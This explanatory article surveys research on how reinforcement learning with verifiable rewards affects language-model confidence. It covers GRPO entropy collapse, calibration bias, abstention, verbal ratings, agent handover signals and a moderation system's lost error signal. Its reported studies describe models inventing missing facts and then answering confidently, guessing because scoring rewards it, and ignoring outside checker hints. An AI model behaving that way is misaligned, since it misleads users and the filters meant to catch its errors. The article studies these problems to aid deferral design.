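When several correct solutions tie, GRPO's sampling tends to favour whichever is already ahead. Lochab and colleagues trace the process. Suppose the model samples eight answers, and two correct paths have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The first turns up 4.8 times on average and the second 0.8 times. Every correct sample gets the same advantage, so the common path receives about six times as much reinforcement in total. The expected change in the log of the ratio between their probabilities is

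η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂),

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage of a correct answer and K the number of samples. The lead grows faster as it gets larger. A path with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 92 percent of groups of eight, and it loses probability whenever another path gains.

Lochab and colleagues checked this on a toy model that chose from a short list of outputs, three of them correct. GRPO moved nearly all the probability to the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all the outputs started equally likely, chance differences in the early samples determined which one received most of the probability.

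This pressure stops on any question where the samples are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. With a reliable checker, GRPO never rewards a wrong answer directly, so confident errors must arise indirectly, when wrong answers share words and steps with answers that training has rewarded on the same question or on others.

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how updating the model on a single token changes the entropy of its next-token distribution at that position.

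| | Token is already probable | Token is improbable |
|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A token counts as probable if its probability is above exp(−H), where H is the current entropy. At an entropy of 0.5, for example, the threshold is about 0.61. The formula is approximate, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the entropy changes in real training runs. Since most sampled tokens are probable, the formula implies that rewarding right answers mostly narrows the model's choices and penalizing wrong answers mostly widens them.

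Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested that implication on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained one version without the updates from below-average answers and another without the updates from above-average ones. The first ended with an average token entropy of 0.015 and the second with 0.884, about 60 times as much. Yet their average accuracies on five mathematics test sets were nearly the same, at 42.3 and 42.7 percent.

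The model can become more accurate without becoming nearly certain of every token. Ordinary GRPO runs reached 44.1 to 45.0 percent accuracy, with final entropies between 0.018 and 0.118. Another version received an entropy bonus whenever its entropy dropped below the level it had before training. It reached 45.4 percent with a final entropy of 0.31.

Entropy also ended lower when the training set was smaller. It was 0.118 after training on about 17,000 problems and 0.024 after training on 616 similar ones, although accuracy was slightly higher with the smaller set. An operator who runs GRPO on a few hundred of its own cases may therefore get an accurate model whose token probabilities are nearly all close to 1.

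### GRPO's bias towards extreme predictions

GRPO's own calculations can also cause overconfidence, even when the reward is designed to produce calibrated predictions. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events that partly depend on chance, such as the result of a biological experiment. The model states a probability, and its reward is the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

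The bias comes from the last step in GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and the model predicts 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. GRPO scores all the predictions in a group against the same recorded outcome, so it computes a separate average and standard deviation for each outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
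|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Reward for predicting 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 0.9 | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.08 |
| Standard deviation in the group | 0.126 | 0.549 | |
| Advantage of 0.9 after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The true advantage of predicting 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549, or about −0.08, so training should discourage it. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4, so training encourages it. The large penalty for being confident and wrong disappears because the standard deviation is equally large, and the advantage then depends only on which prediction did better and how often.

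The same calculation gives the bolder of two equally common predictions an advantage of 2p − 1 when the true chance p is above one-half. This advantage is the same however bold the prediction is, so 0.99 would also beat 0.7, and nothing pulls the model back towards the true probability.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. The model could choose any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with standard GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one-half and 0.01 for every category below it. Those predictions favored the correct outcome about 75 percent of the time, which resulted in an ECE of 0.239. Training without the division reduced ECE to 0.002.

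For the second test, they trained Qwen3-4B on data from gene experiments to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a group of other genes. They tested it on genes that were not in the training data.

| | Synthetic: ECE | Synthetic: AUROC | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
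| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all the runs. Both calibration and discrimination got worse, because pushing different probabilities to the same extreme value creates ties. In the synthetic test, an operator could no longer separate categories with a true rate of 0.95 from those with a true rate of 0.55. On the gene task, the GRPO model's validation reward began to fall early in training, so stopping sooner might have limited the damage.

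In these experiments, models earn rewards for predicting the probabilities of chance outcomes, not for giving ordinary right-or-wrong answers. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards multiplies all the group's advantages by the same positive number, so a wrong answer can't get a higher advantage than a right one. The division still changes how much each question counts, since GRPO divides by 0.5 when half the samples are right and by 0.3 when 90 percent are. But the bias in the table doesn't arise with these rewards, so it can't explain Ma and colleagues' run.

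Removing the division does not always solve the problem, either. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on correctness alone without it. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence on mathematics problems still fell, from 0.644 to 0.502 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.528 in a 30-billion-parameter one. The bias matters more for developers who train a model to predict its own chance of being right, which Bereket and Leskovec describe as the same kind of problem as predicting an experiment's outcome.

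### Whether right answers still score higher

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes RLVR-trained models as systematically overconfident and warns that their confident errors pass through the filters meant to catch them. This is a serious risk for any filter whose threshold was set before RLVR training. How much a new threshold would help depends on whether right answers still get higher confidence scores than wrong ones.

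Jin and colleagues studied this by comparing the average log-probability per token in right and wrong answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right answers higher probabilities. After GRPO, the probabilities of both were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The effect varied with the model's entropy, and was largest with an added entropy penalty, smaller under plain GRPO, and smallest with an entropy reward.

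Jin and colleagues read the narrower gap between right and wrong answers as a loss of discrimination, but a change of scale could also cause it. For example, the log-probabilities of a right answer with an average token probability of 0.80 and a wrong one with 0.70 differ by 0.134. If training made every log-probability four times smaller, the probabilities would become 0.946 and 0.915, and the log-probabilities would differ by only 0.033, but the order would be the same. AUROC depends only on that order, so it would distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report it.

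Ma and colleagues measured AUROC before and after GRPO. In mathematics, it fell by between 0.014 and 0.066 on four of the five sets and rose slightly on the fifth. In programming, it rose on all three sets: from 0.634 to 0.693 and from 0.659 to 0.788 on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and from 0.802 to 0.821 on HumanEval+. PCE also rose on all three programming sets. GRPO thus made the model more overconfident on every set in both fields, while its confidence became somewhat worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in mathematics and better at it in programming.

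For an operator, this is closer to the shifted scores in the earlier example than to the flat ones, so a new threshold, set on cases with known answers, should recover much of what the old one lost. The new threshold has to be set precisely, because when scores average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.03, moving it by 0.01 can change coverage a great deal.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

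All the scores so far come from finished answers, but a system can also read a model's confidence before it starts to reason, or partway through. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence estimates different things at different stages. Before reasoning, it should match the chance that the model will solve the question, P(right | question), and afterwards the chance that this particular answer is right, P(right | question, reasoning, answer). Training can make one of these estimates less accurate without affecting the other.

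*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of mathematics problems. One copy was trained with SFT on correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, another with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward, and a third with on-policy distillation from the same larger model. The confidence score measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, using only the most likely tokens.

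The study measured confidence before reasoning by applying this score to the first token after the question, then checked how well the score predicted whether the model's most common sampled answer would be right. It measured confidence after reasoning by averaging the score over each finished solution, then let only the most confident 10 percent of solutions vote on the answer. The figures are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

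| Further training | Before reasoning: AUROC | Before reasoning: prediction-rejection ratio | After reasoning: accuracy, all samples vote | After reasoning: accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.146 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 0.095 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | −0.478 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.345 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

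After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was typically higher on problems it went on to fail than on problems it solved, and AUROC was below 0.5 on all four sets. The AIME and AMC figures are rough because those sets have only 30 or 40 problems each, but AUROC was 0.255 on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

The study doesn't establish why the order reversed. The score comes from a single token, which often just begins the solution, so it may depend more on how fixed the model's opening phrase has become than on how difficult the problem is for the model.

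The same model had the most useful confidence once it had finished reasoning. Restricting the vote to each model's most confident samples raised this model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and the starting model's by 0.2, but lowered accuracy for the other two. More than half of the 5.4-point gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3 to 40.7 percent. Accuracy on AMC 2023 did not improve.

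This seems to conflict with the narrower gap that Jin and colleagues found after GRPO, but the starting models, scores and tests differ. Choosing among several answers to the same problem is also an easier use of confidence than deciding which problems' answers to release, because the difficulty is the same for every sample. The vote shows that useful information remained in the finished solutions after reinforcement learning, but not that one threshold would work across problems.

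Token-by-token confidence scores on AIME 2024 show when confidence starts to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. In the reinforcement learning model, right and wrong solutions had almost the same confidence at the start and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the SFT model, right solutions had higher confidence nearly all the way through. In the distilled model, right solutions had higher confidence at first, but wrong ones had higher confidence later, which explains why filtering finished solutions by confidence lowered that model's accuracy.

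These patterns affect a system that stops unpromising solutions early to save computation. In the study, the system stopped a solution when its average confidence over a sliding window fell below a threshold. For the SFT model on AIME 2024, accuracy among the remaining solutions rose from 18.8 to 26.9 percent as the token budget shrank to 30 percent of its full size. The reinforcement learning model's accuracy rose from 21.6 to 25.1 percent at half the budget, then fell to 22.9 percent when the budget shrank to 30 percent.

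Waiting until the reinforcement learning model was past roughly the first fifth of a solution gave better results. On MATH500, with 40 percent of the budget, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 79.0 percent. But the rule measures position as a fraction of the solution's final length, which isn't available until the model finishes writing. A working version would have to estimate the length or wait for a fixed number of tokens.

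### Routers that decide before the model reasons

A router that chooses a model as soon as a question arrives can use only confidence measured before reasoning. If it kept the questions where the reinforcement learning model looked confident and escalated the rest, it would do worse than choosing at random. On MATH500, given one problem the model solves and one it doesn't, the router would rank the unsolved problem as safer to keep about three times out of four. Good results for confidence measured on the same model's finished answers would not reveal this problem.

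An operator who wanted to reverse the score would need labelled cases to justify it, and more of them after every update. Reversal would raise the AUROC from 0.320 to 0.680, above the starting model's 0.594. But the reversed score's AUROC would range from 0.536 on AIME 2024 to 0.820 on AMC 2023, and the ranking might not stay reversed on other questions or after more training.

Other simple signals from the question may not help either. Jin and colleagues measured how well Qwen2.5-Math-7B predicted the text of each problem and compared this with how often it solved the problem. The rank correlation averaged only 0.07 over three mathematics sets and stayed small throughout training, so in this case there was little signal for GRPO to remove.

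A trained predictor can do better than first-token probabilities. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on models' internal activations just before the first token of the answer, using questions the models had already solved or failed. Using these probes to route questions between models matched the accuracy of the best single model on the MATH problems at up to 70 percent lower cost. A model's activations can therefore contain information about its chance of success that its first-token probabilities don't show.

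Longer reasoning made that information harder to extract. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for each of GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning settings to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right.

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

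The model's weights are the same in every row, so more training can't explain the drop. The drop is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a model often can't predict from the question alone what answer it will reach after a long chain of reasoning. The non-linear probe recovered most of the loss at the high setting but not at the medium one.

A router for a reasoning model therefore has two problems. Reinforcement learning can reverse the raw confidence score, and long reasoning makes success harder to predict, even with a trained probe. Where a mistake would be serious, the operator can let the smaller model finish before deciding whether to escalate. The smaller model then has to generate a full solution even for questions the router would have escalated immediately, but the operator can use the confidence signal that held up best after training in the one-backbone comparison.

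## Reasoning models asked how sure they are or given unanswerable questions

Customers of commercial reasoning models often can't see token probabilities, so their systems have to rely on what the model writes. The model may decline a question unprompted or rate its confidence when asked. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how well this works. One found that reasoning models decline unanswerable questions less often than ordinary chat models do, while the other found that reasoning models' confidence ratings are better calibrated.

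### Questions nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems.

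Another language model judged whether each reply abstained. A reply counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", asked for the missing fact, or pointed out the false premise. The judge matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. The average comes from only two pairs of models, a Llama 3.3 70B model with its DeepSeek-R1-Distill version and Qwen2.5-32B with its reasoning version, s1.1. Both reasoning models learned by SFT on worked solutions from other reasoning models and did not go through RLVR themselves, so the 24 percent shows the effect of imitating a reasoning model, not of training on a right-or-wrong reward.

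The Tülu 3 checkpoints give more direct evidence about RLVR. Abstention mostly improved during SFT and DPO, then fell after RLVR. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained few examples of such questions. The drop in abstention therefore depends on the training examples as well as the reward.

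When Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 on answerable trivia, by contrast, confident errors rose at every stage. SFT and DPO therefore made the model more willing to decline many unanswerable questions but made its token probabilities a worse guide to correctness at a fixed threshold. Checking only one of these signals would have misled a developer about the other.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. A system that reads the reasoning as well as the answer would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. False alarms are a particular problem with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

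### Asking for a confidence rating

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sources: two trivia sets, and the mathematics and non-mathematics subsets of two harder multiple-choice tests. All of the questions had known answers.

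The researchers prompted each model to solve the problem, think about how confident it was, and choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of the reasoning models rarely thought about their confidence without further prompting, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them start.

In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every test, so one set is probably a copying error. Without one of these sets, the count is 27 of 30, which doesn't change the conclusion. The table shows the other four pairs.

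| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | SuperGPQA, non-mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 71.8% → 73.8% | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.522 → 0.593 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.516 → 0.572 |
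| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.567 → 0.542 |

Calibration improved much more than ranking in most of these pairs. On the non-mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the reasoning models' ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. An operator would gain little there from using the better-calibrated model.

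The ten levels also limit how strict a threshold can be. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ratings above 60 percent closely matched its accuracy, so about 5 percent of its answers in the top level were wrong. At the earlier prices, releasing those answers costs about 5 units each on average, slightly more than the 4 units for review. The operator can't raise the threshold to 0.96 because the scale has no higher level.

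Yoon and colleagues traced the improvement to the reasoning the model writes before it rates its confidence. They had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for a new answer and rating. When GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives and second thoughts, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734.

Removing only hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but also raised AUROC to 0.837. The model now rated almost every answer either 95 or 65 percent, and the answers rated 95 were generally right. This overconfident version had the better signal for deferral, provided the operator set the threshold on cases with known answers.

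Models without reasoning training could get the same benefit. Adding three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to GLM-4's prompt improved its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. Reasoning training seems to help mainly by making the model explore alternatives by default. However, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* found higher ECE on TriviaQA in two models that had learned to reason only through SFT.

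### How both findings can be true

Both studies use the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B as a baseline and include a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their tests differ in three ways that could account for the results.

Yoon and colleagues asked the model for a rating, while Kirichenko and colleagues looked at whether it expressed doubt without being asked. To decline, a model needs both an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a cut-off below which it won't answer. Suppose a chat model declines when it is less than 50 percent sure and a reasoning model only when it is less than 10 percent sure. The reasoning model could then decline far less often even if it were better at judging its chances. Consistent with this, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model, without much loss of precision.

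The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. A confidence rating on a trivia question estimates whether the model has recalled the right fact. On a problem with a missing number, the model first has to notice that the number is missing. If it invents one and does the arithmetic correctly, it may be confident in the result, and being well calibrated about its arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. Neither study asked models to rate their confidence on unanswerable questions, so it is unclear whether a rating would catch these cases.

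The third difference is the signal itself, because GRPO can push token probabilities close to 1, but a written rating is a separate output that also depends on the reasoning before it. A system that asks for ratings may therefore work better after switching to a reasoning model, while one that relies on the model saying "I don't know" gets fewer warnings.

### Longer reasoning

Yoon and colleagues found that confidence ratings improved steadily over the course of a reasoning model's normal output. But when they made the models continue by adding "Wait" at the end, calibration did not reliably improve.

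Kirichenko and colleagues varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the limit, while abstention stayed flat on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. This makes it unlikely that the model failed to abstain because its reasoning was cut short. DeepSeek-R1-Distill showed the same trend, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its reasoning settings.

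Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. They gave the model 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked it to guess the missing labels. As its thinking budget grew, the model increasingly overstated the panel's confidence, and beyond a modest budget its accuracy stopped improving or fell.

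This test measures how well a model judges other people's confidence, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a model knows when its own answer is wrong. Even with its best thinking budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right label 45.0 percent of the time, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason. With web search, it reached 88.3 percent, probably in part because the labelled reports are online. When a question depends on evidence the model doesn't have, searching may improve its confidence judgments more than further reasoning would.

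### Confidence information from outside the model

Some systems pass a checker's second opinion to the model and rely on the model to take it into account. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) tested whether the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B do this, using 500 GSM8K problems. After the model answered, the prompt supplied an outside confidence figure, such as 25 percent, and asked for the model's own confidence.

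The instruct model's ratings were better calibrated than the base model's, with an ECE of 0.28 compared with 0.65. The instruct model reported the supplied figure when the prompt told it to. When the prompt only asked "How confident are you?", its ratings had almost no correlation with the hints (0.036), and they averaged 65 percent after a hint of 25 percent.

Cataneo attributes this resistance to RLHF, but the published comparison has no base-model figures for the conversational question. In one of the three formats that do have them, the base model also ignored the hints, reporting 90 percent when the hint averaged 27 percent. The hints were assigned levels rather than a real checker's verdicts, so a model could be right to ignore one when the answer was correct. A safer conclusion is that deferral rules should use a checker's score directly, because the model's reported confidence may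 not reflect it.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a larger study, found a similar gap between models' self-knowledge and their behavior. It measured 16 models' accuracy in eight subject areas, then gave them tasks that drew on their weaker areas. The models could answer, use a tool or ask for human review. Showing a model its own scores did not significantly reduce how often it went ahead and got the answer wrong. When an outside router used the same scores to restrict what the model could do alone, that rate fell from 60 to 14 percent.

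Part of this fall is automatic, because the model can't fail a task that the router takes away. The measure also doesn't penalize handing over tasks that the model would have got right. Wang reports the fall as 76 percent in one place and 62 percent in another. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Without any scores or router, DeepSeek-R1 attempted and failed 39 percent of the tasks in its weak areas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted and failed 94 percent.

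### Why guessing wins

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers an explanation for why models tend to answer rather than decline. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

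With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, as in the exam scoring described earlier, the expected score for guessing is

p − L × (1 − p).

The table shows this score for several penalties. Declining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
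| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guess only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the argument with experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They reviewed ten prominent tests and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that test may score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers use such tests to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so the incentive to guess can shape a model even when no training reward uses the tests' scoring formula.

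Accuracy scores can hide a difference that matters for deferral, as two OpenAI models show on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent of questions, wrong on 20.8 percent and gave no answer on the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6 percent and wrong on 76.8 percent. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. When the prompt told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8 percent compared with 20.2 percent. Its accuracy had been lower because it withheld doubtful answers, although it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

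The usual RLVR reward creates the same incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving some reward for "I don't know" reduces wrong answers. But this incentive doesn't fully explain the AbstentionBench results, because a guess and a refusal both score 0 on a question with no right answer. More likely, a model trained on solvable problems learns to always produce an answer and keeps doing so on unanswerable ones.

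Models don't always guess, even though most tests are scored in a way that rewards it. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions. A score that depends only on the answer also doesn't directly reward or penalize a separate confidence rating, which may be one reason ratings can stay informative in models that rarely decline.

### Telling frontier models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. In February 2026, they tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree.

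The table shows results for prompts that didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they can be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Share of released answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 47% → 25% |
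| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 45% → 37% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models. Disagreement among repeated answers therefore still helps identify errors in these much larger post-trained models, at least on obscure facts, whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no signal in the small instruct models. The safeguard worked less well for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who judged the safeguard by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

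Stating a penalty of 1 made the models more careful. Without the safeguard, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models nearly always declined more questions as the stated penalty increased, but they still answered too many. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

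In the earlier review example, a wrong answer costs 24 times as much as a right one saves, which is far stricter than a penalty of 9. An operator can't just describe those costs in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. But these models did adjust in the right direction, so a system might state the penalty and also check the answers itself.

### Agents that give a useful warning only at the end

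An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search, can waste a lot of work before anyone sees a result. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's confidence can give an early warning, so that a person or a stronger model could take over sooner. They used five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6, which came out in 2026.

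The agents searched the web to answer questions from two sets about hard-to-find facts, one in English and one in Chinese, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. A run could use up to 80 tool calls, and runs on the English fact-finding questions averaged about 32 steps.

At the last step, the rating separated successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set. It was much more reliable than perplexity, whose AUROC at that step ranged from 0.48 to 0.85. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. A classifier trained on five signals did no better than the rating alone.

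Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. In the English fact-finding set, the agent explicitly abandoned its line of search at least once in 87 percent of runs, and it did so an average of 8.5 times per run. A rating given before a switch applies to a path that the agent later drops. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. In successful runs, the final rating was 15 points above the average for the first 70 percent of the run, while in failed runs it was 6 points below.

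The published precision and recall figures allow a rough estimate of how a handover rule would handle 1,000 runs, 620 of which would fail.

| When the system checks | Hands over if rating is below | Runs handed over | Runs kept | Share of kept runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80 | 565 | 435 | 54% |
| Halfway | 90 | 930 | 70 | 35% |
| At the end | 80 | 300 | 700 | 48% |
| At the end | 90 | 535 | 465 | 32% |

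Halfway through, the lenient rule does little better than chance and the strict one hands over nearly everything. If the system waits until the end, it can keep almost half the runs, but about a third of those still fail. Even then the ratings are far too high, averaging 65 percent with an ECE of 0.34. The AUROC of 0.85 therefore makes the ratings useful for choosing which runs to retry, but it doesn't justify releasing every run rated above 90.

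Li and colleagues found that restarting a task after a low final confidence rating also worked better than making the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. Their restart system lets the agent finish, and if its final rating is below 90, it starts the task again and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For about the same number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on all three question sets with both models tested.

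Early ratings were more informative in coding. On 89 command-line tasks, the ratings from the three models tested had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Agents changed direction less often in these tasks, perhaps because each command can alter files and limit what they can do next. A late warning also does more harm in coding than in web search, where a failure wastes time and computation. A coding agent that reports low confidence only at the end may already have made changes that the person taking over has to undo.

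## A content moderation system that lost its error signal in a model upgrade

An operator can also lose a confidence signal by replacing a commercial model with a newer one. *Alignment is not free* (mlin4589, May 2025), a blog post from the company Variance, describes such a case.

Variance's moderation system used a language model to check content against policies. For each item, the model filled in a true-or-false field indicating whether the content broke a policy, and the system read the log probability of that value. With GPT-4o, this probability helped the system identify false violations, which it suppressed or sent for review.

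When Variance switched to GPT-4.1-mini, every output in its test set had a probability near 1, so Variance could no longer use the probabilities to identify doubtful cases.

### Failed repairs and a replacement

Variance also tried to find the spurious violations using differences in entropy, the spread of probabilities across spans of the output, and perplexity, but none of these worked.

All three use the same kind of data as the original signal. On a true-or-false field, entropy can't add anything, because with two options it depends only on the probability p of the chosen one. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, entropy falls steadily, so both scores rank the answers identically. At p = 0.999, the entropy is

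−0.999 log 0.999 − 0.001 log 0.001 ≈ 0.008,

and the token's perplexity is 1.001. Measures that cover the rest of the output could in principle contain more information, but they didn't help Variance.

The company then stopped relying on probabilities. It required the model to explain each violation and cite the policy involved, and it added filters. Variance says that precision, the share of reported violations that are real, eventually rose.

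With this approach, a program or a second model can detect some errors in a policy citation by checking it against an outside source, however confident the first model was. But higher precision doesn't prove that the new system is better overall. Suppose 700 of 1,000 reported violations are real, and a filter removes 200 spurious ones and 100 real ones. Precision rises from 70 to 86 percent, but the system now misses 100 violations that it used to catch.

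### What a test set of false positives can show

Variance's test set contained only false positives, items the model had wrongly flagged as violations. The set could show that GPT-4.1-mini gave its wrong answers a probability near 1, but not whether it gave right answers an even higher one. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so nobody could calculate it from this set.

The missing comparison matters because the scores may have shifted but still separate real violations from spurious ones. Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, for example, still ranked its answers fairly well by confidence after GRPO had pushed its average confidence above 0.98. If every spurious violation had a probability of 0.999 and every real one 0.9999, a threshold of 0.9995 would separate them perfectly, but if both kinds had 0.999, no threshold would. The false positives would have the same scores in both cases,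 so those scores alone can't show whether a threshold would work.

The cause is even less certain than the size of the loss. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that GPT-4o had also gone through post-training. Its signal had been useful, so post-training in general can't explain the difference, although a change in its method or amount might. GPT-4.1-mini is also a smaller model, and the post mentions distillation as a possible cause. In reply to the comment, mlin4589 called the link to post-training "more of a hunch" and hoped someone would try to reproduce the result.

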